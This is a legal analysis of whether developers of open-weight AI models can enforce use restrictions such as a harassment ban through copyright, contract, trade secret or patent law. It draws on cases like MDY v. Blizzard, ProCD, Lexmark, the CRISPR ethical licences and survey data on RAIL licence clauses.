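The program that runs the model is probably protected, since people wrote it. But developers usually publish weights in standard formats so that many programs can load them, and Ana could delete the developer's program and use another. If the format were unusual, programmers could work out how to read it and write their own program. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to allow this after the Supreme Court ruled for Google against Oracle in 2021.

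### The case for a human author

In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, arranged the scene and chosen the lighting, even though he hadn't chosen each grain of the picture. A developer can argue that selecting data, designing the model and deciding how it should behave are similar choices. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers it an open question whether such choices amount to authorship of the weights.

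Henderson and Lemley concede that developers have considerable control over a model's overall behaviour, and that researchers have trained models to take a particular political viewpoint. They answer that this control is at least as remote from the individual weights as a prompt is from an image. Defenders of the comparison with photography would reply that remoteness from the details was never the test. But a photographer can look at the picture and decide whether it is the one intended, and nobody can do that with billions of weights.

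No American court seems to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. In early 2026 the Supreme Court left standing a ruling that a work must have a human author, but that case concerned an image whose owner had named a machine as its only creator. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, report no settled precedent on the question and think protection unlikely. A developer probably has the best chance if it picked or wrote the training examples individually for a small specialised model, but it would still have to overcome the objection that weights are functional.

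### Can "do not harass" be a condition?

Even if a court recognised copyright in weights, the developer would still have to show that harassment takes Ana outside the licence in a way that matters under copyright law.

Open-source licences show that licence conditions can be enforced. Jacobsen wrote software for model railways and published it under the Artistic License, which let anyone copy and change it on certain conditions. According to Stanford CIS (2008), a research centre at Stanford's law school, Katzer copied and modified some of the files without describing the changes or including the licence information. The trial court thought this was only a breach of contract, partly because the licence was so broad. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) the appeals court disagreed and treated the terms as enforceable through copyright. Henderson and Lemley stress that this mechanism depends on copyright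 in the underlying work; without copyright, the licensor has no permission to withdraw.

A condition is a licence term that limits the permission itself, and breaking it can be infringement. Any other promise in the licence is a covenant, and breaking it gives the owner only a contract claim. Callahan (2010) explained how to tell the two apart in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states.

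Blizzard makes the online game World of Warcraft. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels automatically. By September 2008, MDY had sold about 120,000 licences, for revenue of $3.5 million. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs. The trial court held MDY liable for helping players to infringe Blizzard's copyright, among other wrongs, and entered judgment for $6.5 million.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the copyright ruling partly because the ban on bots was a covenant rather than a condition. Nothing in Blizzard's terms made the permission to play depend on obeying it. Courts prefer this reading when the wording is unclear, since someone who breaks a condition can lose all their rights. A drafter can address this by stating plainly that the licence applies only while the user complies.

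The other reason is harder to get round. A copyright claim can succeed only if the licensee did something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as reproducing or distributing the work. The opinion gives the example of a licence to make one copy of a book, on terms that forbid reading the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches the contract.

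Ana's computer copies the weights into memory the same way whether she is writing threats or a birthday poem, so the developer objects to the threats, not the copying. Blizzard was in the same position, because each player's computer copied the game into memory. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) quotes the court's worry that software owners could otherwise turn any "disfavored conduct" into infringement. Under the court's rule, "do not use this model to harass" almost certainly fails as a condition, whatever its wording.

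Terms about copying, changing or distributing the model are much more likely to be enforceable through copyright. Examples include a requirement to include the licence with every copy, which resembles the terms in *Jacobsen*, and a ban on publishing a version without its safeguards. A ban on fine-tuning a model to produce sexual images of real people lies in between. It concerns a harmful purpose, but the user has to adapt the model to break it, and adaptation is one of the copyright owner's rights.

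Terminating a licence may work where a condition on use fails. Blizzard's terms also allowed it to end a player's licence for breaking the rules. Someone who kept playing after that would be copying the game without a licence, so Blizzard's complaint would be about copying. Similarly, Ana's harassment would not infringe, but running the model after her licence had ended might. A court could still object if the licence ended automatically at the first abusive message, because that comes close to treating the abuse as infringement. Blizzard's terms let the company choose whether to terminate, which suggests that a developer would be safer ending Ana's licence by notice.

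Open distribution creates a further difficulty for a copyright licence, because American law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the copies needed to run it. World of Warcraft players could not rely on this rule because they were only licensees. The Ninth Circuit looks at whether the publisher calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. Blizzard's players could pass the game on only if they deleted their own copies and the next player accepted the terms. An open-weight licence usually lets people share the file freely, so Ana could argue that she owns her copy and may keep running it. Her argument works only if weights count as a computer program, which a developer claiming copyright might well accept.

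### What a contract adds, and whom it binds

A contract requires agreement but not copyright. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they studied. American courts generally treat such terms as contracts, and Newman and Sawicki quote Lemley's 2006 finding that every court to consider terms accepted through an "I agree" button had enforced them. Terms that are only linked from a page are much harder to enforce, and terms mentioned near a sign-in button fall in between.

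So a developer should require people to click to accept the terms before they download, as Meta does for Llama on its official pages, though many developers don't. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026 and found that only 106 had a use policy in their documentation. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' pages do not refer to it, and most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence grants broad rights, does not ask anyone to accept it, and contains a complete list of conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues think it leaves no room for a separate ban on certain uses. A developer who wants an enforceable ban should not rely on a separate policy alongside an Apache licence.

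If Ana did click, she is liable for breaking her promise. The usual remedy is compensation for the developer's loss, but the harassment harmed someone else. A court could order Ana to stop, though the developer would find that order harder to get than a copyright owner would.

Termination also works differently in a contract, because the restrictions may end with the agreement. An AV1 patent still prohibits unlicensed products after the licence ends. If the developer owns no right in the weights and the agreement simply terminates, Ana could argue that she has no remaining duty to the developer and may use the file as she likes. The drafter therefore has to add promises that outlast the licence, above all to stop using the model and delete it.

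None of this applies to Ben. Ana did nothing wrong by giving him the weights, since open-weight licences are meant to let people share them. If the licence required her to impose the same terms on him and she forgot, the developer has a claim against her but no contract with him. Henderson and Lemley point out that people also re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Courts have occasionally let restrictions on a particular object, such as a copy of a program, bind whoever later holds it. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would help AI companies, which probably own nothing for the restrictions to attach to.

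A developer might have a claim against someone who helps licensees break their promises. In the Glider case, Blizzard claimed that MDY had interfered with its contracts, and the Ninth Circuit sent that claim back for trial. The AI equivalent of MDY would be a company selling a tool made specifically for breaking a model's terms. The claim would not cover Ben, who only uses the model himself.

### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

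American law also limits how far a developer without copyright can rely on contract. Contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule known as pre-emption. As one appeals court has recognised, the rule can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict material that Congress deliberately left free for anyone to use.

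Federal appeals courts disagree about how far the rule extends to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Zeidenberg had bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM whose terms forbade commercial use, and put the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, enforced the terms. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. The directory is a good comparison for weights because ProCD spent a lot compiling something that copyright probably did not protect. Many other courts follow *ProCD*.

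The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is stricter. Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbid copying the transcriptions. It accused Google of showing them in search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and Google said it had paid those who did. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the court threw out the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law governs.

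In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, went further. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data. X does not own its users' posts, so it sued for breach of its terms. Courts in such cases usually ask whether the state-law claim adds something that copyright does not require. Alsup asked instead whether enforcing the terms would obstruct Congress's aims, and found that it would, for three reasons. X would exclude others from material it had only a non-exclusive licence to use, people would lose the right of fair use, and X would gain control over facts and other material that belongs to everyone. He distinguished X's terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, from a contract negotiated between two experienced companies. An open-weight licence is much closer to X's terms.

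Henderson and Lemley use these cases to distinguish two kinds of restriction that often appear in the same AI licence. They think bans on training competing models are the most likely to fail. With such a ban, a developer tries to control the copying and reuse of outputs it does not own, which is almost exactly what Genius attempted. Competition law and the doctrine of copyright misuse also count against such bans. In one leading misuse case, the court refused to enforce a copyright because the licence barred customers from competing for 99 years.

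Responsible-use terms are more likely to survive copyright preemption. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on malicious code protects public safety, so a court could well find that neither duplicates copyright. Alsup said that his reasoning does not cover privacy laws. Henderson and Lemley believe such narrow terms should survive unless they are a cover for commercial restrictions, but they warn that his approach could still defeat some of them. A term has better prospects if it is narrow, clear and far removed from copying.

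This ranking partly reflects what they would like courts to do, since they consider bans on competition harmful. They would like to see some responsible-use terms enforced, so their doubts about those terms are more persuasive. They would still prefer that legislatures, not companies, decide which uses of AI to forbid.

A term closely tied to copying therefore works well as a copyright condition but is vulnerable as a contract promise, while a ban on harassment is weak as a copyright condition but safer as a contract promise. The table applies the cases to four typical terms. Its middle column assumes that copyright protects weights. No court has yet ruled on any of these terms for a model.

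| Term | As part of a copyright licence | As a contract promise in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Include this licence with every copy | Strong, as in *Jacobsen* | Doubtful where courts follow *Genius*, because it controls copying |
| Do not train competing models on the outputs | Weak, because the developer probably owns no copyright in the outputs | Weakest, on Henderson and Lemley's view |
| Do not use the model to harass | Weak, because of the Glider ruling | Fairly good, because it concerns conduct and not copying |
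| After termination, stop running the model and delete it | Strong, unless the user owns the copy | Uncertain, because it looks like control over copying |

The last row matters most for anyone borrowing from AV1. A court might award damages against Ana for harassment but refuse to order her to delete the file, because deletion is the sort of remedy copyright owners get. The developer's best answer is *ProCD*, where the court enforced a limit on the use of material that probably had no copyright. The outcome may therefore depend on where the user lives, or on which state's law and courts the contract names.

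A 2004 ruling could let developers avoid this problem entirely. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that ideas fall completely outside the subject matter of copyright, so federal law did not block a state-law claim about them. If weights are merely a procedure, a developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to them. Henderson and Lemley think the ruling contradicts the Copyright Act and hope other courts will ignore it.

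### Trade secrets and hacking laws

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can cover weights that a company keeps on its own servers or shares with a few partners who promise confidentiality. Publishing the weights for anyone to download ends their secrecy, so neither Ana nor Ben would owe anything under trade secret law after termination. The developer may still have secrets in its training data and unpublished code, but Ana never had those. She may also study the model to work out how it was made, because American trade secret law allows reverse engineering.

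Laws against hacking do not fill the gap. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that people who may lawfully use a computer system do not commit the federal hacking offence merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, and Ana is using her own computer. Henderson and Lemley also consider it a stretch to call removing a model's safeguards hacking, since the developer has already handed over the entire file. The US Copyright Office has said that getting round a model's safeguards does not break the separate law against circumventing copy protection.

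The Ninth Circuit did hold MDY liable under one part of that law, for selling a tool that got round a control on access. Blizzard had software that kept bots off its servers, and MDY changed Glider to avoid detection. Blizzard could use such a control because World of Warcraft players must connect to its servers, whereas people who run a downloaded model never have to connect to the developer.

### Stronger claims in Europe?

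Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work, meaning one with no human author, is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years. A company that organised and paid for a training run fits that description well. It would still have to show that a list of weights is a literary work and that it is original, and originality is difficult to show for something a computer produced. The British government has consulted on abolishing this protection. If the claim succeeded, the copyright would apply to Ben as well as Ana.

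EU law has no such rule, although Ireland's national law does. EU copyright requires a work to reflect its author's free and creative choices, and Henderson and Lemley cite European scholarship that raises doubts much like their own. Unlike the United States, the EU also has a right that requires no creativity. Since 1996, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it for 15 years. If weights qualified, Ana could not lawfully copy the model to another machine or pass it on after her licence ended, and the developer could seek damages and a court order. The same would apply to Ben, because the right does not depend on a contract.

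Weights fit the definition badly, though. A database consists of independent items that people can look up individually, such as addresses or football results, but a single weight is meaningless without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing material, not creating it, and training creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU. Mistral in France could claim it, but the American and Chinese companies behind most leading open-weight models generally could not. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* points out that the training set itself may be a protected database, but this helps little against Ana, who has the weights and not the training set.

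Contracts may be more dependable in Europe than in the United States. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch company that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept its terms. It held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, the EU's database rules do not stop the owner from restricting its use by contract, though national law still applies. Hansen, Xu and Samberg note in *Contractual Override* that other jurisdictions have clearer statutes than the United States to stop contracts from removing certain user rights, such as those that protect research. A ban on harassment, however, interferes with none of these rights. A European court would therefore have less reason than one in New York to throw out a claim against Ana if she clicked to accept the terms.

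## Using patents to restrict how a model is used

A patent could cover Ana's harassment, which probably doesn't infringe copyright, and could bind Ben, who has no contract with the developer. Patent owners can stop others from using their inventions. Suppose the developer holds a patent on running the model and lets everyone run it for free, except for a list of forbidden purposes. Ana then infringes when she runs the model to write threats. Ben would infringe by doing the same, even if he has never read the licence, because patents bind people who haven't agreed to anything.

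This design keeps the free patent grant of the AV1 licence but changes what limits it. An AV1 licensee has full permission until it sues for patent infringement, whereas this design would never permit using the model for harassment. The developer could therefore sue over such use without first terminating anyone's licence.

### Licences limited to certain fields

Patent lawyers call such a limit a field-of-use restriction. The leading American case concerned amplifiers that worked in both cinema sound equipment and home radios. The patent owners licensed one manufacturer for the home market only. It sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures for use in cinemas, and both companies knew that the licence did not allow this. In *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that a patent owner may confine a licensee to some of the fields in which an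 invention is useful. A licensee who makes and sells the invention for another field infringes, and so does a customer who buys it knowing that the licence does not cover the sale.

A ban on harassment would extend this idea from markets to purposes. Under the amplifier licence, the manufacturer could tell from the order which market it was supplying, but Ana could switch between permitted use and harassment from one prompt to the next. Nothing in the ruling obviously bars such a restriction, since a patent owner may refuse to license an invention at all, but the ruling gives little guidance on how a court would treat one.

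The court also left open whether a notice attached to a device could bind someone who bought the device in the ordinary course of trade, a question that matters a great deal for downloads. It had agreed to consider the question, but according to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices decided not to answer it because nobody had sold these amplifiers under the patents. Almost eighty years later, the court decided the question against patent owners.

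### What a sale does to a patent

Lexmark sold some of its printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them. Other companies refilled the empty cartridges and resold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost. According to Justia's summary of *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), a patent owner who sells a product gives up all patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions come with it, but may still be able to enforce the restrictions as a contract. Lawyers call this loss of patent rights exhaustion, and the law firm Haynes Boone explains that it applies wherever in the world the sale takes place.

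Exhaustion covers patented methods as well as patented objects. LG had licensed its computer patents to Intel, and Quanta built computers with chips bought from Intel. In *Quanta v. LG* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Intel's authorised sales had exhausted LG's method patents, because the chips' only reasonable use was to carry out the patented methods. A weights file looks similar, since people can do little with it except run the model.

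*Lexmark* did not overrule the amplifier case. The *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* quotes the court's example of a computer developer that licenses a manufacturer to sell its machines only for non-commercial use by individuals. If the manufacturer sells one to a business, the developer can sue the manufacturer for infringement. But a sale that complies with the licence exhausts the patent, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Announces 'Uniform and Automatic' Rule for Patent Exhaustion* explains. Someone who properly buys the computer for home use and then takes it to the office does not infringe the patent.

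For AI models this would leave a large gap. If a phone manufacturer took the developer's patent licence, obeyed every term and sold phones with the model installed, buyers could use the model for harassment without infringing the patent. The developer could require the manufacturer to ban harassment in its customer contracts, but the ban would be a contract term, not a patent restriction.

### Is a free download a sale?

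Most users pay nothing for open weights, but that alone does not preserve the developer's patent rights. LifeScan gave away about 60% of its blood glucose meters, expecting to earn money from the disposable test strips, and sued a company that sold cheaper strips. In *LifeScan Scotland v. Shasta Technologies* (2013), the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, ruled against LifeScan, treating a gift like a sale. National Law Review's *Exhausting Patent Rights Without Sale* reports that this was the first time the court had considered products distributed for free, and that one of the three judges dissented. But the ruling concerned "an authorized and unconditional transfer of title", as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson.

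The outcome therefore depends on whether the person who downloads a model becomes the owner of a copy. A developer would argue that it only gives conditional permission and transfers nothing. It could point to *Lexmark*, where the court distinguished a licence from a sale because a licence does not pass title to a product. Ana would answer that she has a complete file, which she can keep for as long as she likes and has no duty to return. Her freedom to share it, which supports her claim to own her copy under copyright law, would also help her here.

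Even if Ana owns her copy, exhaustion may not cover further copies. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer who had lawfully bought patented soybeans could not grow new generations without permission, because exhaustion applies only to the item sold. Ben's copy of the weights is a new one that Ana made. The developer might therefore keep its patent rights against Ben but lose them against Ana, which is roughly the reverse of its position under contract law. However, the Court limited its decision to the seeds in that case, and no American court seems to have ruled on exhaustion for a downloaded model.

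### Patent misuse

Under a defence known as patent misuse, courts also refuse to enforce a patent while its owner is using it to control things it does not cover. More broadly, American law restricts licences that extend past the patent's expiry, reach technology outside the patent, or help competitors to collude (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021, *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*).

A ban on running the patented model to write malware seems safe from a charge of patent misuse, because every forbidden act is a use of the invention. A clause that forbids licensees to write malware with any tool goes beyond the patent, and a ban on training competing models is open to the same objection. Scheinerman and Sherkow say that American authorities do little to police licences, given how many there are. A developer would most likely face the misuse argument as a defence in a lawsuit it had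 brought.

### The genome-editing licences

Biologists have already tried this approach. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, owns some of the basic patents on CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and flexible tool for changing DNA. In September 2016 it announced a licence that let the seed company Monsanto use CRISPR in agriculture, with three prohibitions. The institute's chief business officer explained them in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* (Rozen).

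The first prohibition concerns gene drives, which spread a new gene rapidly through a whole wild species. Gene drives might stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria but could also disrupt ecosystems. The second concerns sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. No company had ever sold any, and in 2000 the United Nations biodiversity convention had recommended a moratorium on developing them. The third concerns tobacco, but licensees may still study the plant as a model organism, as long as the research is not aimed at selling tobacco, and may use it to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins.

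*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) found similar terms in the Broad's earlier, exclusive licence to Editas Medicine, a company that develops treatments for human disease. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (sperm, eggs and the cells that produce them), or to modify animal cells to grow organs for transplant into people. The licence (*Exhibit 10.22* on CapEdge) excludes transplant organs from its definition of the licensed "Field", so no separate rule of conduct was necessary. The same sentence excludes livestock, which looks like an ordinary division of markets. A patent owner can use the same technique for ethical and commercial limits, and outsiders may struggle to tell them apart.

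Many companies have accepted such terms. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* reports that the institute has signed more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014, with firms such as Promega, GenScript and Thermo Fisher Scientific, and that it does not license human germline editing to anyone. Universities and non-profit bodies may use the tools for research without a written licence. The detailed restrictions therefore bind mainly companies that have negotiated a contract and are known to the Broad, whereas an open-weight developer does not know who its users are or how many it has.

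A laboratory mouse is a closer parallel to a model download. Britain's Medical Research Council supplies mice made with CRISPR under the *Caribou Limited Use Label License*. Caribou Biosciences gets its CRISPR rights from the University of California. Buyers may not use the mice for human germline editing or gene drives, among other things. They may pass the mice on only in limited circumstances and with the label attached. The terms also cover the offspring. After *Lexmark*, an American court would probably find that the sale had exhausted the patents in the mouse itself. But the label also lets Caribou enforce the terms in its own name, as a beneficiary of the contract between the seller and the buyer.

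### What scholars say about ethical licensing

Guerrini and colleagues were enthusiastic about this approach because a patent owner can act alone and quickly, while legislators need agreement among many groups. The owner usually knows the technology well and can fit the terms to each licensee, who has a reason to respect terms it negotiated. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines, and the patent's expiry gives society a deadline for deciding what it wants. The researchers also noted that restrictions make a licence less valuable, so licensees expect a discount, and that many patent owners will not want to judge what is ethical. The argument about negotiation does not apply to open weights, since users accept the terms without negotiating them.

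Critics question patent owners' authority to impose such restrictions. A World Health Organization expert committee called licence restrictions efficient but "certainly not democratic" (quoted in Matthews, Brown and colleagues, 2021, *Role of Patents and Licensing in the Governance of Human Genome Editing*). The committee still thought patents could help alongside other measures, and proposed a meeting of patent holders to discuss ethical terms. Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*, wants licensors to work from established principles of bioethics and asks where a company should look for guidance on its terms.

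*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) adds that the method serves bad aims as easily as good ones. Myriad Genetics, for example, used patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop competitors from offering wider and cheaper tests. The paper also cautions that ethical terms are voluntary, so patent holders may adopt different ones or drop them when profits are at stake. Scheinerman and Sherkow likewise warn lawmakers that the restrictions could quickly be reversed. So far, though, the two rival camps have agreed on the most serious cases, as the Broad and Caribou both forbid germline editing and gene drives.

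### Has anyone enforced such a licence?

The Broad does not seem to have enforced its restrictions against anyone. The best-known forbidden use became public in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. The Chinese authorities punished him, and no patent owner appears to have played a part.

A better example comes from Alzheimer's research. In 1993 Alan Roses and colleagues at Duke University linked a gene variant called APOE4 to the disease. Duke patented tests for it and licensed them exclusively to Athena Diagnostics. Roses thought the variant did not predict the disease reliably enough to justify testing healthy people, so the licence allowed testing only for patients already diagnosed with dementia. Stanford Law School's *Using Patents as a Gavel* (2024) reports that Smart Genetics, which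 held a sublicence from Athena, began selling risk assessments directly to the public in March 2008. Duke wrote to the company repeatedly to object. Smart Genetics withdrew the test and had gone out of business by October.

The account mentions no lawsuit and does not establish that Duke's letters caused the closure. It stresses that Duke gave up money by refusing to enter the market for predictive tests. However, Athena had a near-monopoly on the tests that remained, so its commercial interest aligned with Roses's principles. Smart Genetics was also an easy target because it was a known licensee openly selling a forbidden product. In 2011, when the genetics company 23andMe announced its own Alzheimer's risk report, Roses publicly reminded the company of Duke's patent. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Mayo v. Prometheus* that some methods based on natural phenomena cannot be patented,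 which cast doubt on all patents of this kind.

### Who owns patents on AI?

The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions in patent filings from 2014 to 2023. More than 38,000 of them came from China, and Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were among the largest filers. A few patents matter much more than the rest. For example, Google obtained a US patent in 2019 on the transformer, the network design that its researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use.

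The first claim of that patent describes a network with two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the output. Many of today's chat models have only a decoder, so they may fall outside the claim, but Google later obtained a patent on decoder-only networks. Google does not seem to have sued anyone over either patent.

Most open-weight developers therefore own, at best, patents on their improvements to a design that someone else invented. What such a patent could restrict depends on which step it covers.

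| Patent on | Who needs a licence | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A way of training models from scratch | The company that trains the model | No need, because running the weights involves no training |
| A feature of the network that the weights depend on | Everyone who runs the model | Switch to another model |
| A faster way of running models | Whoever uses that technique | Run the model another way, perhaps more slowly |
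| A way of fine-tuning | People who adapt the model with it | Fine-tune by another method |

Only the second row would apply to Ana and Ben if they only run the model. A developer could try to get this coverage by building a patented calculation into the network before training. As with AV1, nobody could then run the weights properly without performing the patented step. But a harasser, unlike a maker of AV1 players, can switch to an alternative, and several strong models are available under the MIT licence.

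A patent on something every language model needs would remove that escape. Its owner could write rules for other companies' models as well as its own, including models whose developers want no restrictions. The objection about democratic legitimacy would be much stronger against such an owner than against a developer that limits the use of its own product.

### Validity, timing and borders

Anyone sued for infringement can argue that the patent is invalid. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and since 2014 they have applied the *Mayo* test to software patents. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit invalidated patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. It held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable, but it left room for patents that improve machine learning itself. A patent on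 a new network design therefore has a better chance of surviving a challenge than one on a new application.

Inventions must also be new. AI researchers publish quickly, so a defendant has plenty of earlier work to search. In Europe, a developer that publishes a technical report on its invention before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one. American law gives the developer a year after publication to apply.

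The main difficulty with patents is the delay before they can be enforced. An owner cannot sue for infringement until the patent office grants the patent, and Google waited more than two years for its transformer patent. By then most users may have moved on to a newer model, so a patent would be useful only if the developer kept the same design over several generations. The term is long enough, since it lasts twenty years from the application and models stay in use for far less time.

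Getting patents in every country would be expensive. The annex to the mouse licence lists applications for a single CRISPR invention in some forty countries and regions, and few AI developers would pay for that many to support a ban on harassment. If Ben lives in a country where the developer has no patent, he can run the model there for any purpose without infringing the developer's patents.

Winning a case might not help the developer much either. Scheinerman and Sherkow explain that courts usually award the patent owner a royalty or order the infringer to stop. The normal royalty on a free licence is zero, although a court could set a price for the uses that the licence excludes. The developer would want an order to stop, but since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer grant one automatically when a patent owner wins.

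### Patents that developers have already given away

The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many open models and much of the software that runs them, includes a patent licence. Everyone who contributes code gives users a free and irrevocable licence to any of their patents that the contribution necessarily infringes, alone or combined with the project. Users lose this licence if they sue, claiming that the software infringes a patent, but not if they misuse the software.

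Google published transformer code under Apache 2.0 in 2017 and its language model BERT on the same terms in 2018. People who run that code have Google's permission to use it for any purpose. The permission probably doesn't extend to programs that others wrote independently, because the licence covers the published work and not the invention in general. Similarly, a developer that released last year's model under Apache 2.0 has not necessarily licensed its patents for this year's model.

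Developers may also license their patents unintentionally. When they publish a new model, they often add the code for running it to shared projects such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, which uses Apache 2.0. If their patent covers running the model, that contribution probably licenses the patent to everyone who uses the library, including people who use it for harassment. A developer who wanted to use a patent to enforce a list of forbidden uses would have to keep its code out of these projects, which would make its model harder for everyone to run.

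## Defining the forbidden uses and the event that ends the licence

Whichever legal right a developer relies on, the licence has to state what users may not do and which event, or trigger, ends their permission. In the AV1 licence, filing a patent suit is both the forbidden act and the trigger. In a licence with use restrictions the two can differ. For example, a developer can forbid harassment but end the licence only when a court finds someone guilty of it.

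### Lawsuits and misuse compared

Suppose a company wants to buy a phone maker. Its lawyers can check whether the phone maker still has its AV1 licence by searching court records for patent suits by the phone maker and its affiliates, which gives them a fairly reliable answer within days. If the phone maker also used an AI model whose licence ended at the first harassing message, the lawyers would need to know what every employee had ever typed into it, which even the phone maker doesn't know.

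A lawsuit has a filing date, so anyone can work out which phones the company sold while it had a licence. Harassment often builds up over weeks, from rude messages to threats, and reasonable people could disagree about which message ended the licence. A lawsuit also names the company that brought it, whereas a prompt might come from an employee, a customer or someone with a stolen password.

Suing for patent infringement is a deliberate act, but people can misuse a model without knowing it. For example, a recruiter might rank job applicants with a model that marks down older candidates. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence (2022) forbids any use that "has the effect of discriminating" against protected groups, even if the user did not intend it. If such a breach ended the licence automatically, the recruiter would lose it without noticing.

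The wording of AV1's litigation trigger also leaves some doubt about which patent suits count, but a court would need to settle that only once. Whether Ana's messages amount to harassment depends on the messages, so a ruling about her would settle little for the next user.

### How far the restrictions extend

The AV1 licence covers a limited set of patent claims, tied to one specification and one piece of official software. AOMedia uses the W3C's definition of a necessary claim as it stood on 5 February 2004, so later changes to the W3C policy do not affect the licence.

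Use restrictions usually extend much further. Under OpenRAIL-M they cover the model, every modified version and any other model trained to imitate it, including one trained only on text that the original produced. If Ben used BLOOM's answers to train his own small model, that model would count as a derivative even though it contained none of BLOOM's weights. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to the first three generations of its Gemma models, define derivatives in nearly the same way.

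The restrictions also cover the model's output. OpenRAIL-M makes users accountable for their output "and its subsequent uses", and no use of the output may contravene the licence. Read literally, this makes a newspaper that drafts an article with the model responsible if a reader later quotes the article to harass the mayor. Google's terms place the same responsibility on "you and your users", although they exclude outputs from the definition of a derivative. Nobody loses an AV1 licence because of what a viewer does after watching a film. To be workable, the trigger should cover only what licensees do with the model themselves and what they knowingly help others to do.

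The list of forbidden uses may also change after a company downloads the model. Google reserves the right to update the uses forbidden by its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* from time to time. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates a policy by its web address, and the policy refers readers to that address for the most recent copy. A company that checked the rules in 2024 might therefore have to argue in 2026 about which version binds it. BigScience avoided the problem by printing its thirteen restrictions in an attachment to the licence, which is the closest equivalent to AOMedia's fixed date.

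### What licence writers forbid

The best evidence of what developers choose to forbid comes from an online tool that builds RAIL licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), by the tool's makers, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, analyses 308 licences created with it between March 2024 and May 2025. Every licence contains ten mandatory clauses, and users can add up to fifteen optional ones.

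The mandatory clauses forbid:

- discrimination and the exploitation of vulnerable people
- use in policing, courts, immigration or asylum, such as predicting who will commit a crime
- spreading falsehoods for profit or to deceive the public
- imitating someone's face or voice without consent
- chatbots that do not disclose that they are machines and get consent
- fully automated decisions that create or end binding obligations
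- automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, unless the person is told and can appeal
- inferring private facts about people without their consent
- medical advice from systems without accreditation, with some exceptions
- weapons and warfare

The table shows how often users added each of the optional clauses, in shortened form.

| Share of licences | Optional clauses |
|---|---|
| 25% | Intentional deception, including hiding a system's known dangers |
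| 24% | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others |
| 23% | Breaking any law |
| 21% | Harassing, threatening or bullying people |
| 20% | Spreading personal information that can harm someone |
| 19% | Malware and other content meant to harm computer systems |
| 18% each | Discrimination in jobs, credit or housing; publishing material without disclosing that a machine made it; defamation |
| 17% each | Military or nuclear weapons; academic dishonesty |
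| 16% | Military surveillance |
| 14% each | Activities that risk death or injury, or that involve controlled drugs; medical advice without human validation |
| 13% | Inciting violence and other activities that risk death or injury |

Harassment and malware are standard examples of AI misuse, but the tool makes the clauses on them optional, and only about a fifth of users added them. The mandatory clauses don't measure demand, because users could not remove them. McDuff and colleagues list malware among the three most popular choices, but it ranks sixth in their figures. They suggest that few people chose the clauses on death and injury because it is hard to imagine a text generator causing either. Users may also have thought that the mandatory clauses on weapons and medicine already covered the worst cases.

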